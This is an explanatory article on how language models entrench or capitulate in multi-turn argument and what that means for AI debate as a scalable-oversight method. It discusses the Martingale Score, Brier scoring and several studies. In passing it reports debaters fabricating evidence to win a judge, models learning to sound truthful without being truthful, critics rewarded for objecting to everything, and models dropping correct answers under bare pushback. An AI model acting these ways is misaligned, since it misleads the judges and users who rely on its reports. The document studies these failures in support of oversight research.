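# Entrenchment and Capitulation in Multi-Turn Argument, and Their Consequences for AI Debate as Oversight

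## How AI debate works and who in it should change their mind

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check without help. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides which has the better case. In training, the verdict is also used as the reward, so the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins.

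AI debate depends on arguments changing somebody's mind, and language models don't do this reliably. Over a long exchange, they tend to hold their original view more strongly, whatever the evidence (entrenchment). They also abandon correct answers when someone objects without giving a reason (capitulation). The harm from either failure depends on the model's role. A debater assigned a side is supposed to keep defending it, but a judge that never changes its mind ruins the debate.

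### Judging work one could not have done

In much of a language model's training, a person or another model scores its output, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. This works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may lose this ability once AI systems outperform them, and may also be unable to assess a system's justification of its own work. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight.

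In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small choices, and its instructions omit some of the rules it should follow. It might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished paper very hard to judge directly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues note in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if raters cannot tell true from false, a model trained on their ratings will learn to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

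*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise work they cannot evaluate alone. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise success at others that they cannot demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, a flaw may be too subtle for a person to find, so a second system could point it out. But that criticism may itself be mistaken, so someone has to point out the mistake, and so on, until the exchange becomes a debate. The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. They support the proposal with a theorem about idealised debaters and a comparison to the board game Go, in which a beginner cannot evaluate a champion's opening move but can count the score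 once two champions have played the game out.

### A short debate, turn by turn

The basic game is zero-sum and has two debaters, Alice and Bob. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they see nothing more they could say to change the judge's mind. If Alice has no reply to Bob's point about the expedited passport, Bob wins and receives a reward of, for example, +1, while Alice receives −1.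 Training then makes Bob's kind of play slightly more likely and Alice's slightly less likely.

The judge changed sides twice, and was right to each time given the arguments so far, but Alice never changed hers. If she had switched from Alaska to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost immediately, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural, since people learn from each other during a discussion. They reply that they care about the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available. A debater in this scheme changes its mind between debates, so after losing with Alaska it opens with Bali next time. But a system still in training may well meet an argument mid-debate that it had not thought of.

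A small experiment in the same paper illustrates why it may help to hold debaters to a fixed claim. Two programs tried to persuade an image classifier which handwritten digit a picture showed, and the classifier saw only six pixels, three from each program. With six random pixels, it got 59.4% of images right. After a debate between an honest player and a liar, it got 88.9% right if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but 74.4% if any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar, which could then change its answer during the debate. This is a toy setting, and the players could not lie about the pixels themselves, but the results suggest that a fixed claim helps the honest player by giving it something specific to rebut.

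### Who chooses the side

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers, even the same answer, so that training would not reward a debater for defending an answer it knew was false. Many experiments have instead used assigned debate, in which one debater is told to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. Experimenters assign the sides because, if both debaters were inclined to be honest, they would never learn whether the judge can catch a liar.

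Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not, and they could reveal only short quotations from it. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time. For comparison, the researchers invented consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges in consultancy were right 74% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were equally accurate in both formats. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that consultancy already happens whenever a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

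Forcing a model to argue for an answer it believes is wrong is artificial, and it makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added open versions of both formats. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it believes. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it would have given anyway, and the antagonist has to defend the other. Weak judges followed a mistaken protagonist less often than a mistaken consultant, but they also did slightly worse with a correct protagonist than with a correct consultant. The researchers applied the protagonist label afterwards, to whichever debater in their assigned debates had been given the model's own answer, so no debater chose its side or could have changed its mind.

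In a fourth format, one system, the generator or proposer, writes a solution and a critic comments on it, so there are no longer two rival answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a version of this on programming and logic problems. Their critic could agree or disagree, which made it more of a checker than an advocate. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a similar format to train a model on mathematics. Their judge voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward r was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r, so if six of the eight votes favoured the generator, it got 0.75 and the critic got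 0.25.

### Debates that end in a verdict and debates that end in agreement

"Debate" also refers to a quite different method. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a model each propose an answer, read one another's reasoning and revise until they settle on a common answer, which is the output. This method has no judge and no weaker party to protect, and its aim is only to get more questions right.

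Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared how competitive and consensus-seeking debate go wrong when the task is to find errors in a model's work. Debaters competing for a judge's vote made overconfident claims and fabricated evidence. Debaters seeking agreement echoed each other, and a strong model working with a weaker one gave up its own correct judgement to reach consensus. Chen and colleagues relate competitive debate to what theorists of argument call a persuasion dialogue, where each party wants to win the other over. They would like models to imitate an inquiry dialogue instead, where the parties want to establish whether something is true.

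Some protocols fall in between. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has two models work towards consensus or, if they can't agree, towards identifying the exact point on which they differ, to help a non-expert judge model.

This difference affects how to interpret the evidence on entrenchment and capitulation, because much of it comes from models in conversation with no judge present. When a model gives in during a discussion that ends in agreement, the group's answer changes directly. In a judged debate, the judge instead loses someone arguing for a position that might have been right, but may still reach the right answer.

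### What each role should do with a good argument

Like a barrister, a debater assigned a side should keep defending it even against a good argument, because the judge needs someone to press the case to the end. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instructed their debaters to hold a consistent line of reasoning. The researchers feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift to a shared position and say the same thing in different words, so the judge would hear only one case.

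An assigned debater can still become entrenched in its private estimate of its chance of winning. A barrister arguing for acquittal still owes the client an honest account of the odds, and a debater should likewise lower its stated chance of winning when its opponent makes a good point, even though its side stays the same. This estimate matters in the holiday game, where Alice resigns when she thinks she cannot win the judge back. A debater can also keep its side without defending every statement made for it. Irving and colleagues considered giving each turn to a fresh agent, so that the Alice who speaks seventh would have no motive to defend a mistake by the Alice who spoke second.

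The judge has no side to defend and must update. Michael and colleagues had their judges state a probability for each answer before the first speech and again every round. They scored the judges on their final probability for the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Judges become entrenched when they weigh arguments by whether the conclusion fits what they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. They capitulate when they go along with whoever is most fluent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Judges can also capitulate to each speaker in turn. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If every new statement still reverses that opinion at the end, the debate is not working.

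A debater that chose its own answer, unlike a barrister arguing an assigned side, has put that answer forward as true. It should therefore concede when given a sound refutation, but not when merely asked "are you sure?" The same standard applies to a critic that was free to agree with the generator. An entrenched critic keeps attacking after the generator has successfully answered its objection, while a capitulating critic withdraws a sound objection because the generator repeats its answer more firmly.

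The rules often prevent these roles from updating or penalise them for it. Elasky and colleagues do not let either speaker switch position within a round, so the critic can show good judgement only in its opening decision to agree or disagree. In the mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried using a prompt called "Honest Broker" to instruct the critic to confirm correct solutions, but they kept its reward at 1 − r. A critic that followed the prompt and helped a correct solution win all eight votes would have received no reward.

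### How far a belief should move

Someone who should update a belief should do so by a particular amount, as well as in a particular direction. The prior is the belief they hold before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the belief they hold afterwards. Under the standard rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls conditionalization, the posterior probability of a claim should equal its prior probability given the evidence.

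Take a judge with 100 answers to assess, of which 60 are right. Before any critique, the sensible prior for each answer is 60%. A critic now claims to have found a failing test case against 28 of the 40 wrong answers and, because critics make mistakes, against 12 of the 60 right ones. The judge therefore meets this objection 40 times, and in 12 of those cases the answer is right after all. So the objection should take the judge from 60% to 12/40, or 30%:

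P(right | objection) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.30

A person or model is calibrated if the claims they consider 30% likely turn out to be true about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Measuring calibration requires many answers.

The Brier score penalizes inaccurate probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for rain forecasts because forecasters were tailoring what they said to the scoring system. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. Brier added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, while the common version today counts only one of them and runs from 0 to 1. On the common version, if something happens with frequency p and the forecaster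 always says f, the score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster controls only the second part, which is zero when f equals p. Brier wrote that a forecaster who hopes to do better by claiming certainty is "fooling nobody but himself".

On the 40 answers that drew the objection, the judge who moves to 30% scores 0.21. A judge who stays at 60% and one who overreacts and drops to zero both score 0.30, because each is 30 points from the right figure.

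Calibration alone is not enough to tell a judge who ignores the critic from one who listens. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A judge who ignores the critic and gives every answer a 60% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated. A judge who listens might give 30% to the 40 answers the critic objected to, of which 12 are right, and 80% to the other 60, of which 48 are right. This judge is also perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.18, compared with 0.24 for the first judge (lower is better).

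The same arithmetic shows when disagreement alone should change a probability estimate. An antagonist instructed to object will object to all 60 right answers and all 40 wrong ones, so its objection is not evidence, and the judge's probability should stay at 60% until the antagonist gives a good reason. But suppose a critic is free to agree, and disagrees with 12 of the right answers and 28 of the wrong ones. Its disagreement alone should lower the probability to 30%, and a generator that lowers its confidence in response has not capitulated. This holds only while the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones; Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the critic was better at this than the judge. It also depends on the critic's reward. A critic that earns 1 − r has a reason to object to all 100 answers, and if it learns to do so, its disagreement is no more informative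 than the antagonist's.

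## Entrenchment: definition, measurement and evidence

Entrenchment is a systematic tendency to become more confident in what one already believes, regardless of the evidence. Suppose someone thinks a bill will probably pass, reads ten articles for and against it, and ends up more certain that it will. The articles may have justified the change. But if the person becomes more certain about nearly everything they look into, always in the direction they were already leaning, good articles can't explain the pattern.

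*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) defines entrenchment this way to measure something close to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and reading evidence so that it favours what one already thinks. Confirmation bias is hard to measure directly because the experimenter has to know how much each piece of evidence ought to count. If a model's forecast goes from 70% to 85%, it is hard to tell from that one case whether its reasons justified the extra 15 points. A pattern over hundreds of forecasts is easier to judge. The paper uses "belief" to mean only the probability that a model's output expresses, and leaves aside whether models believe things as people do.

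### Behaviour that resembles entrenchment

A model can be overconfident from the start without being entrenched. If it assigns 80% confidence to each of a set of answers, 60% of which are right, and still does so after a long discussion, its calibration is poor, but the discussion has not made it worse. A debater that keeps defending its assigned side is not necessarily entrenched either.

A debater is right to hold firm against a weak argument, and sometimes should become more confident after hearing one. In the earlier example of the judge with 100 answers, the critic's silence about an answer should raise the judge's confidence in it from 60% to 80%. A debater can learn from a weak reply in the same way, because a capable opponent would probably have used a better argument if there was one. But a strong reply then has to lower the debater's confidence, and over many debates the decreases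 have to balance the increases. A debater that grows more confident after both weak and strong replies is no longer responding to them.

### Why the average change should be zero

The balance between rises and falls is exact, and the test that He and colleagues devised depends on it. Before the critic speaks, the judge is at 60%. There is a 40% chance of an objection, which would take the judge down to 30%, and a 60% chance of silence, which would take the judge up to 80%. The average of the two possible end points, weighted by how likely they are, is where the judge started:

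0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.60

The same holds for any claim H and any evidence e that might turn up:

Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up all the ways H could be true. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The standard example is a fair game of chance, where a gambler's expected holdings after the next bet equal their current holdings. Intuitively, someone who expects to be more confident in a belief tomorrow already has a reason to raise their confidence now.

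The judge in this example is certain to change their mind, either down by 30 points or up by 20, but the expected change is zero.

The calculation uses the judge's own probabilities, so the changes will average out over a real batch of answers only if those probabilities match how often the answers are right. If 75% of the answers are right, a judge who starts at 60% will drift upwards on average, even if they reason flawlessly from that starting point.

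### Turning the property into a score

To test a model, He and colleagues record its starting belief b on many questions and the change Δb by the end of a stretch of reasoning. They then fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It equals the covariance of the change in belief with the starting belief, divided by the variance of the starting belief. If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the covariance is zero, and so is the slope.

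Take four questions on which two reasoners, A and B, start with the same beliefs.

| Starting belief | A ends at | A's change | B ends at | B's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

The average starting belief is 0.5, so the four starting beliefs differ from it by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The squares of these differences add up to 0.20. For A, multiplying each difference by the matching change and adding the results gives 0.07, so the slope is 0.07/0.20 = +0.35. For B, the sum is −0.10 and the slope is −0.5.

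A shows the pattern of entrenchment. Its beliefs spread out towards certainty, and its change was 3.5 points more positive for every 10 points higher it started. B's beliefs moved towards the middle, as they would if B gave up its first opinions too easily.

The intercept β₀ absorbs any shift that all the questions share. If a third reasoner raised all four beliefs by 0.1, the slope would be zero even though the average change would be 0.1.

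### Six models thinking aloud and debating

He and colleagues tested six models released in 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, two models from DeepSeek (V3 and R1) and two from Meta's Llama 4 family (Maverick and Scout). Some questions asked for forecasts of real events and came from Metaculus and Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post their opinions and ask others to persuade them otherwise. The rest asked the model to act as a senior reviewer for a machine-learning conference and predict from a paper's abstract and reviews whether the conference would accept it.

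He et al. tested two ways of reasoning. In chain of thought, a model writes out its reasoning step by step. In debate, two copies of the model argue opposite sides. They gave the model either no instructions, instructions to consider that it might be wrong, or instructions to argue only for its existing belief. Six models, three domains and three sets of instructions made 54 setups for each way of reasoning.

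A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and wrote down a probability after each step. The table gives the average score per step over the 18 setups in each domain.

| | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, average score | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Chain of thought, setups above zero | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Debate, average score | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
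| Debate, setups above zero | 6 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

In chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The three negative scores were all in paper review, under the instruction to argue only for the existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. (He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for chain of thought in paper review, but this matches their individual scores only if the three negative scores are counted as positive.) Telling models to consider that they might be wrong hardly reduced entrenchment. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction, a difference well within the margin of error.

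These slopes apply at each step, so even small ones can accumulate. If the same slope holds at every step and beliefs spread out from 50%, a belief that began at 70% would reach 74% after five steps at the average forecasting slope and 83% at the average ChangeMyView slope.

The debate results depend heavily on the domain. The forecasting scores are mixed in sign, and none differs significantly from zero. All 18 paper-review scores are positive, and 11 are significant. He et al. conclude from their pooled data that debate reduces entrenchment, but in paper review, debate's average score was more than twice that of chain of thought. A debate turn may contain more argument than a chain-of-thought step, so the two methods' scores are not strictly comparable.

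The two copies argued opposite sides throughout the debate, and the probabilities came from the model reading along. The scores are therefore evidence about the beliefs of an observer who hears both sides, as the judge does in AI debate. They don't measure whether either debater became more convinced of its own case.

He and colleagues also compared the scores with accuracy. In chain-of-thought forecasting, setups with a Martingale Score near zero had a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by answering 50% every time. Setups with a Martingale Score around 0.04 did worse than 0.25. The association held after controlling for domain, model, instructions and reasoning method. It did not appear in paper review, which He and colleagues suggest may be because acceptance decisions are a noisy guide to quality.

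They describe the link as causal, but a comparison between setups can't support a claim that strong. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because when forecasts are hardly better than chance, almost any move towards certainty makes the Brier score worse. They also plotted the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so a strongly negative slope counts as a violation just as a strongly positive one does. The correlation is better evidence that predictable changes of belief go with poor forecasts than that entrenchment in particular causes poor forecasts.

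### Ways the score can mislead

A reasoner that never changes its mind gets a perfect score, because every change is zero and so the slope is zero. The judge who ignored the critic and gave every answer 60% would pass the test, even though listening to the arguments is a large part of a debate judge's job. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), which examines the martingale property in language models, acknowledges that a reasoner must satisfy the property to count as fully Bayesian, but that satisfying it doesn't guarantee the reasoner is Bayesian or even well calibrated.

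The opposite mistake is also possible, because correcting an underconfident start can produce the same positive slope as entrenchment. If claims like reasoner A's four turn out to be true 10%, 35%, 65% and 90% of the time, then A started out underconfident and its reasoning moved every belief to the right figure. Its Brier score improved from 0.165 to 0.159, but its Martingale Score is still +0.35. This matters for language models because the first recorded belief comes from the beginning of the output, when a model's stated beliefs may be too cautious. A positive slope is better evidence of entrenchment when the final beliefs are less accurate than the starting ones.

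Errors in measuring beliefs push the score the other way. If the reading of a starting belief happens to be too high, the next reading will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have retreated. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the effect for a perfect Bayesian whose beliefs are read with independent errors of variance σ²:

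expected score = −σ² / (Var(b) + σ²)

The four starting beliefs in the worked example have a variance of 0.05. An error of typically 5 points (σ² = 0.0025) would give a perfect Bayesian a score of about −0.05, which is larger than the average forecasting score in the table. Akke and colleagues propose a correction that uses the belief from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to those in the two later readings. When they tested it on a simulated ideal reasoner, the original method gave −0.035 and the corrected one gave +0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

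If the errors in He and colleagues' data were also independent, their positive scores understate the entrenchment, and there could be slight entrenchment in debate on forecasting despite its near-zero scores. But their reading model filled in a whole sequence of beliefs at once, so an error at one step may well have carried over to the next.

The more serious doubt is whether that model was measuring the writer's belief. Its prompt asked for the model's own opinion after seeing the reasoning, as a probability "according to your assessment as an independent third-party observer". The model could be persuaded by an argument that the writer didn't find decisive, and it could also be entrenched itself. He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's readings with those of other models and two people. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, so they broadly agreed on which beliefs were high and which were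 low. This agreement is weaker reassurance about the score, because the score depends on small changes from one step to the next.

### Debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, put the question to the debaters. They used ten models available in early 2025: o3-mini and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B from Google, Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B from Alibaba, and DeepSeek's chat model and a small version of R1. Each debate was on one of six policy motions adapted from a schools' debating championship, and Prasad and Nguyen assigned the sides.

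Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. Both debaters wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. The rebuttal had to quote the claim it was attacking, and the final speech had to compare the two cases. After each of its speeches, a debater bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning and wrote down its reasons, which its opponent couldn't see.

| Condition | Bet after opening | Bet after rebuttal | Bet after final speech | Debates in which both ended above 75% |
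|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copy of itself, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copy of itself, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copy of itself, with the bets shown to both sides | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so the average bet over both sides should be 50% at every stage. In debates between different models, the average bet was 23 points too high after the opening speeches and 33 points too high at the end. College debaters also overestimate their chances, but the models' bets varied much less than the students' bets.

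Telling models that their chance of winning was 50% removed the initial overconfidence on average, but their confidence still rose during the debate. Opening bets varied by model, with o3-mini betting exactly 50 in every debate and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaging 36. Most of the rise in this condition came after the rebuttal, and the last increase, of 1.3 points, was not statistically significant.

Other changes to the prompt made the rise smaller, so the escalation depends partly on how the task is framed. When Prasad and Nguyen asked debaters to think through why their opponent might win as well as why they themselves might, the average bet rose about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. When they told a model that its opponent was highly skilled, though the opponent was a copy of the same model, the rise was 6.7 points.

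This is strong evidence of confidence escalation, but the pattern differs from the one the Martingale Score detects. An average rise violates the martingale property, because the expected change should be zero, but it raises the intercept and may leave the slope unchanged. In the condition with stated odds, the slope must have been negative. The standard deviation of the bets shrank from 13.6 points on the first bet to 9.0 on the last. The slope of the last bet on the first can't be greater than the ratio of the two, 0.66, so the slope of the change on the first bet was −0.34 or lower, which means that debaters who opened low rose by more, on average, than debaters who opened high.

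So these debaters moved towards believing their side would win, whether or not they had believed it at the start. A debater that opens at 36% and closes at 55% has grown more confident by abandoning its initial view that it would probably lose. Between different models, the spread widened from 7.9 to 10.1 points, and the slope could have been positive or negative.

### What the bets were about, and when the debaters placed them

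A debater's bet measures how likely it thinks it is to win, which can differ from what it thinks of the motion. It may expect to win with a bad case because it expects the judge to miss the flaw, and it could raise its bet from 70% to 80% while thinking no better of the motion. Policy motions also have no answer key. The experiment therefore tests whether debaters can tell how the debate is going, which they must be able to do if they are to resign when they have lost. It does not show whether a debater that had chosen an answer to a factual question would give it up after a sound refutation.

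The wording of the bets adds some doubt. Prasad and Nguyen asked the models to think of the number as an amount of dollars, hoping this would make them careful. But a gambler with a 60% chance of winning at even odds should stake everything if they care only about the average return. Unlike the Brier score, such a bet doesn't reward someone for reporting 60%. The models' private explanations also didn't always match their bets. Fewer than half contained a number, and in those that did, the number disagreed with the bet in 9% of cases between different models and in 20% of cases when both sides could see the bets.

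The timing of the bets is a separate problem. Each debater bet after writing its own speech for the round but before seeing its opponent's, so at the last bet it had seen three speeches for its own side and two for the other. Perhaps a debater raises its bet because it has just read a good case for itself, and would lower it again once it saw the reply.

This weakens Prasad and Nguyen's claim that it is logically impossible for both sides to have more than a 75% chance of winning. The claim would be true if both had the same information. With different information, two well-calibrated debaters can occasionally both be that confident, because each has written a strong speech the other hasn't seen. But this can happen in at most a third of debates. For example, if both sides bet above 75% in 30 of 90 debates, and only the winner does in the other 60, the 120 high bets produce 90 wins, a success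 rate of exactly 75%. If both sides bet that high more often, fewer than 75% of the high bets would win. In debates between different models, both sides bet above 75% in 61.7% of cases.

The timing cannot explain the averages either. However little each debater has seen, calibrated bets must average 50% over both sides, because that is the rate at which debaters win. A calibrated debater allows for both the speech it is about to write in its own favour and the unseen reply to come. A debater that failed to allow for the unseen reply each time would produce much the same rise, but it would be neglecting missing evidence rather than rejecting evidence it had seen. A further bet after the opponent's last speech could have separated the two explanations.

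The lack of a reliable verdict is a smaller problem. Prasad and Nguyen had a jury of AI models decide the debates between different models, but the jurors disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts. They also favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. These unreliable verdicts make it impossible to tell which individual bets were too high, but the average bet should still be 50%, because if one debater should bet 70%, the other should bet 30%.

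### Confidence that rises while answers improve

Rising confidence can accompany better answers. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), two reasoning models from 2025, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, discussed 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered, the other could accept or dispute the answer, and either could change its answer. There was no judge.

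Models that kept their answer after criticism reported no less confidence than before, and those that switched were often more confident in their opponent's answer than they had been in their own. The high confidence is not surprising in itself, because the prompt had told the first speaker to be self-confident. Accuracy still rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1. In 577 cases, the discussion corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had initially held with more than 90% confidence.

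Some of this extra confidence was warranted, because agreement between two different models is evidence for their answer, provided they don't share the same mistakes. A model that keeps its answer while the other still disagrees lacks this evidence. Its unchanged confidence would be reasonable only if the criticism it received was usually worthless, but the gains in accuracy show that much of the criticism was sound.

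*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rise in confidence without asking models how confident they were. The researchers gave personas to four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B) and had pairs of agents debate 131 everyday moral dilemmas, chosen because human raters disagreed about them. After each turn, an agent rated who was more to blame on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen rating. This probability was higher at the end of a debate than at the start, whether or not the agent had changed its rating.

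This makes it less likely that confidence escalation is only a habit of writing large numbers. However, the ratings have no right answers, and the rise among agents that changed sides can't be entrenchment in their original view. The probability may also rise because the growing transcript makes one rating easier to predict.

### Evidence from 2026

All the results so far come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Several studies from 2026 examine belief change in other settings, but none repeats Prasad and Nguyen's bets.

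*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studied debates in which copies of the same model argued about whether evidence supports a claim. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with correctness. Answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right 63% of the time, compared with about 58% for answers given with at least 90% confidence. Debate had done little to make confidence more informative. The 0.69 correlation does not show entrenchment, however, because a perfect Bayesian's later beliefs also resemble its earlier ones.

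*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared each change in a model's beliefs with the change Bayes' rule required, in games where the model had to infer its opponent's strategy. The two matched fairly well in the early rounds, but the match worsened and the model's changes became smaller as play went on. A model that slowly stops updating need not have a positive Martingale Score, so this method detects rigidity that the score can miss. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly compared models with an ideal reasoner given the same evidence. With reasoning mode off, the models' beliefs were far from the ideal after only a few experiments. Turning it on narrowed the gap. This fits the one exception He and colleagues noted, which was that DeepSeek R1, the only model in their main tests trained to reason at length, was the least prone to entrenchment.

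The study closest to a replication of the Martingale Score on 2026 models found the opposite result. Akke and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 search for the best chemical or biological recipe over ten rounds of experiments. After each round, the models saw the results and chose the next batch. A smaller model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave each ingredient of being in the best recipe. The slope was negative at every step, even after correction for measurement error, which means the models overreacted to new data. It stayed negative when the prompt disguised the chemistry as an abstract puzzle. Beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose showed the same pattern.

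Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench when they reason without new data and overreact when they receive it. This would reconcile their result with that of the earlier study, where the chains of thought added no outside information. But a negative slope can be doubted for the same reason as a positive one. A model that began with an overconfident guess about chemistry and then corrected it would also produce a negative slope, and beliefs did move about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones.

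In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) found resistance to new information instead, using a test where every turn has a provably correct answer. A model reads invented rules, such as "zarks normally glow", and concludes that a particular zark glows. Later lines may confirm the conclusion or reveal an exception that overturns it. Sadhu and colleagues subtracted the model's accuracy on updates that overturn its current belief from its accuracy on updates that support it. A model that always repeated its last answer would get the largest possible gap, 100 points, but a Martingale Score of zero.

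They tested nine models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, several versions of Gemma 4 and some older models. Nearly all were more accurate when the update agreed with them. Several models correctly said that an update weakened the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway, so difficulty in understanding the update can't fully explain the gap. It may explain part of the gap without any bias, since exceptions may be harder to work out than confirmations.

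These last two findings are compatible because the evidence differed in strength. An exception to a rule should overturn the conclusion, whereas a few noisy experiments should change beliefs only a little. A reasoner that revises its beliefs by a medium amount whatever the evidence will underreact in the first case and overreact in the second. Akke and colleagues cite earlier experiments with drawn cards in which people did this and language models also overreacted to weak signals. If debaters and judges behave the same way, they will change their minds too little after a sound refutation and too much after an empty objection.

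## Capitulation: giving way to pushback that contains no argument

Capitulation means dropping an answer after a challenge that adds no evidence or argument. Suppose a model correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The user replies "I don't think that's right", and the model apologises and says Sydney. If the model had started with Sydney and moved to Canberra after the same reply, the change would have been a correction. The user gives no reason in either case, so only someone who knows the answer can tell capitulation from correction.

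Experimenters usually challenge every answer, right or wrong, so the challenge, like the antagonist's objections in the earlier example, gives no evidence about whether the answer is correct. Outside experiments, people object more often when an answer is wrong, so losing a little confidence when challenged can be reasonable.

### Answers abandoned and answers repaired

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) builds on the FlipFlop experiment (Laban et al., 2023), in which asking models "Are you sure?" made them change their answers and become less accurate. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, 200 trivia questions and challenged every answer with a message like "I think that's wrong".

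| | Right after the challenge | Wrong after the challenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 48 | 71 | 119 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 69 | 81 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The model gave up 71 of its 119 right answers (60%) and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones (15%), so its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%.

Many studies report only a flip rate, the share of answers that change. Here 83 of 200 answers switched between right and wrong, a flip rate of 41.5%. A model that abandoned 12 right answers and corrected 71 wrong ones would have the same flip rate but finish with 178 right answers instead of 60. A low flip rate can also mislead, because a model that never changes its answers never corrects its mistakes.

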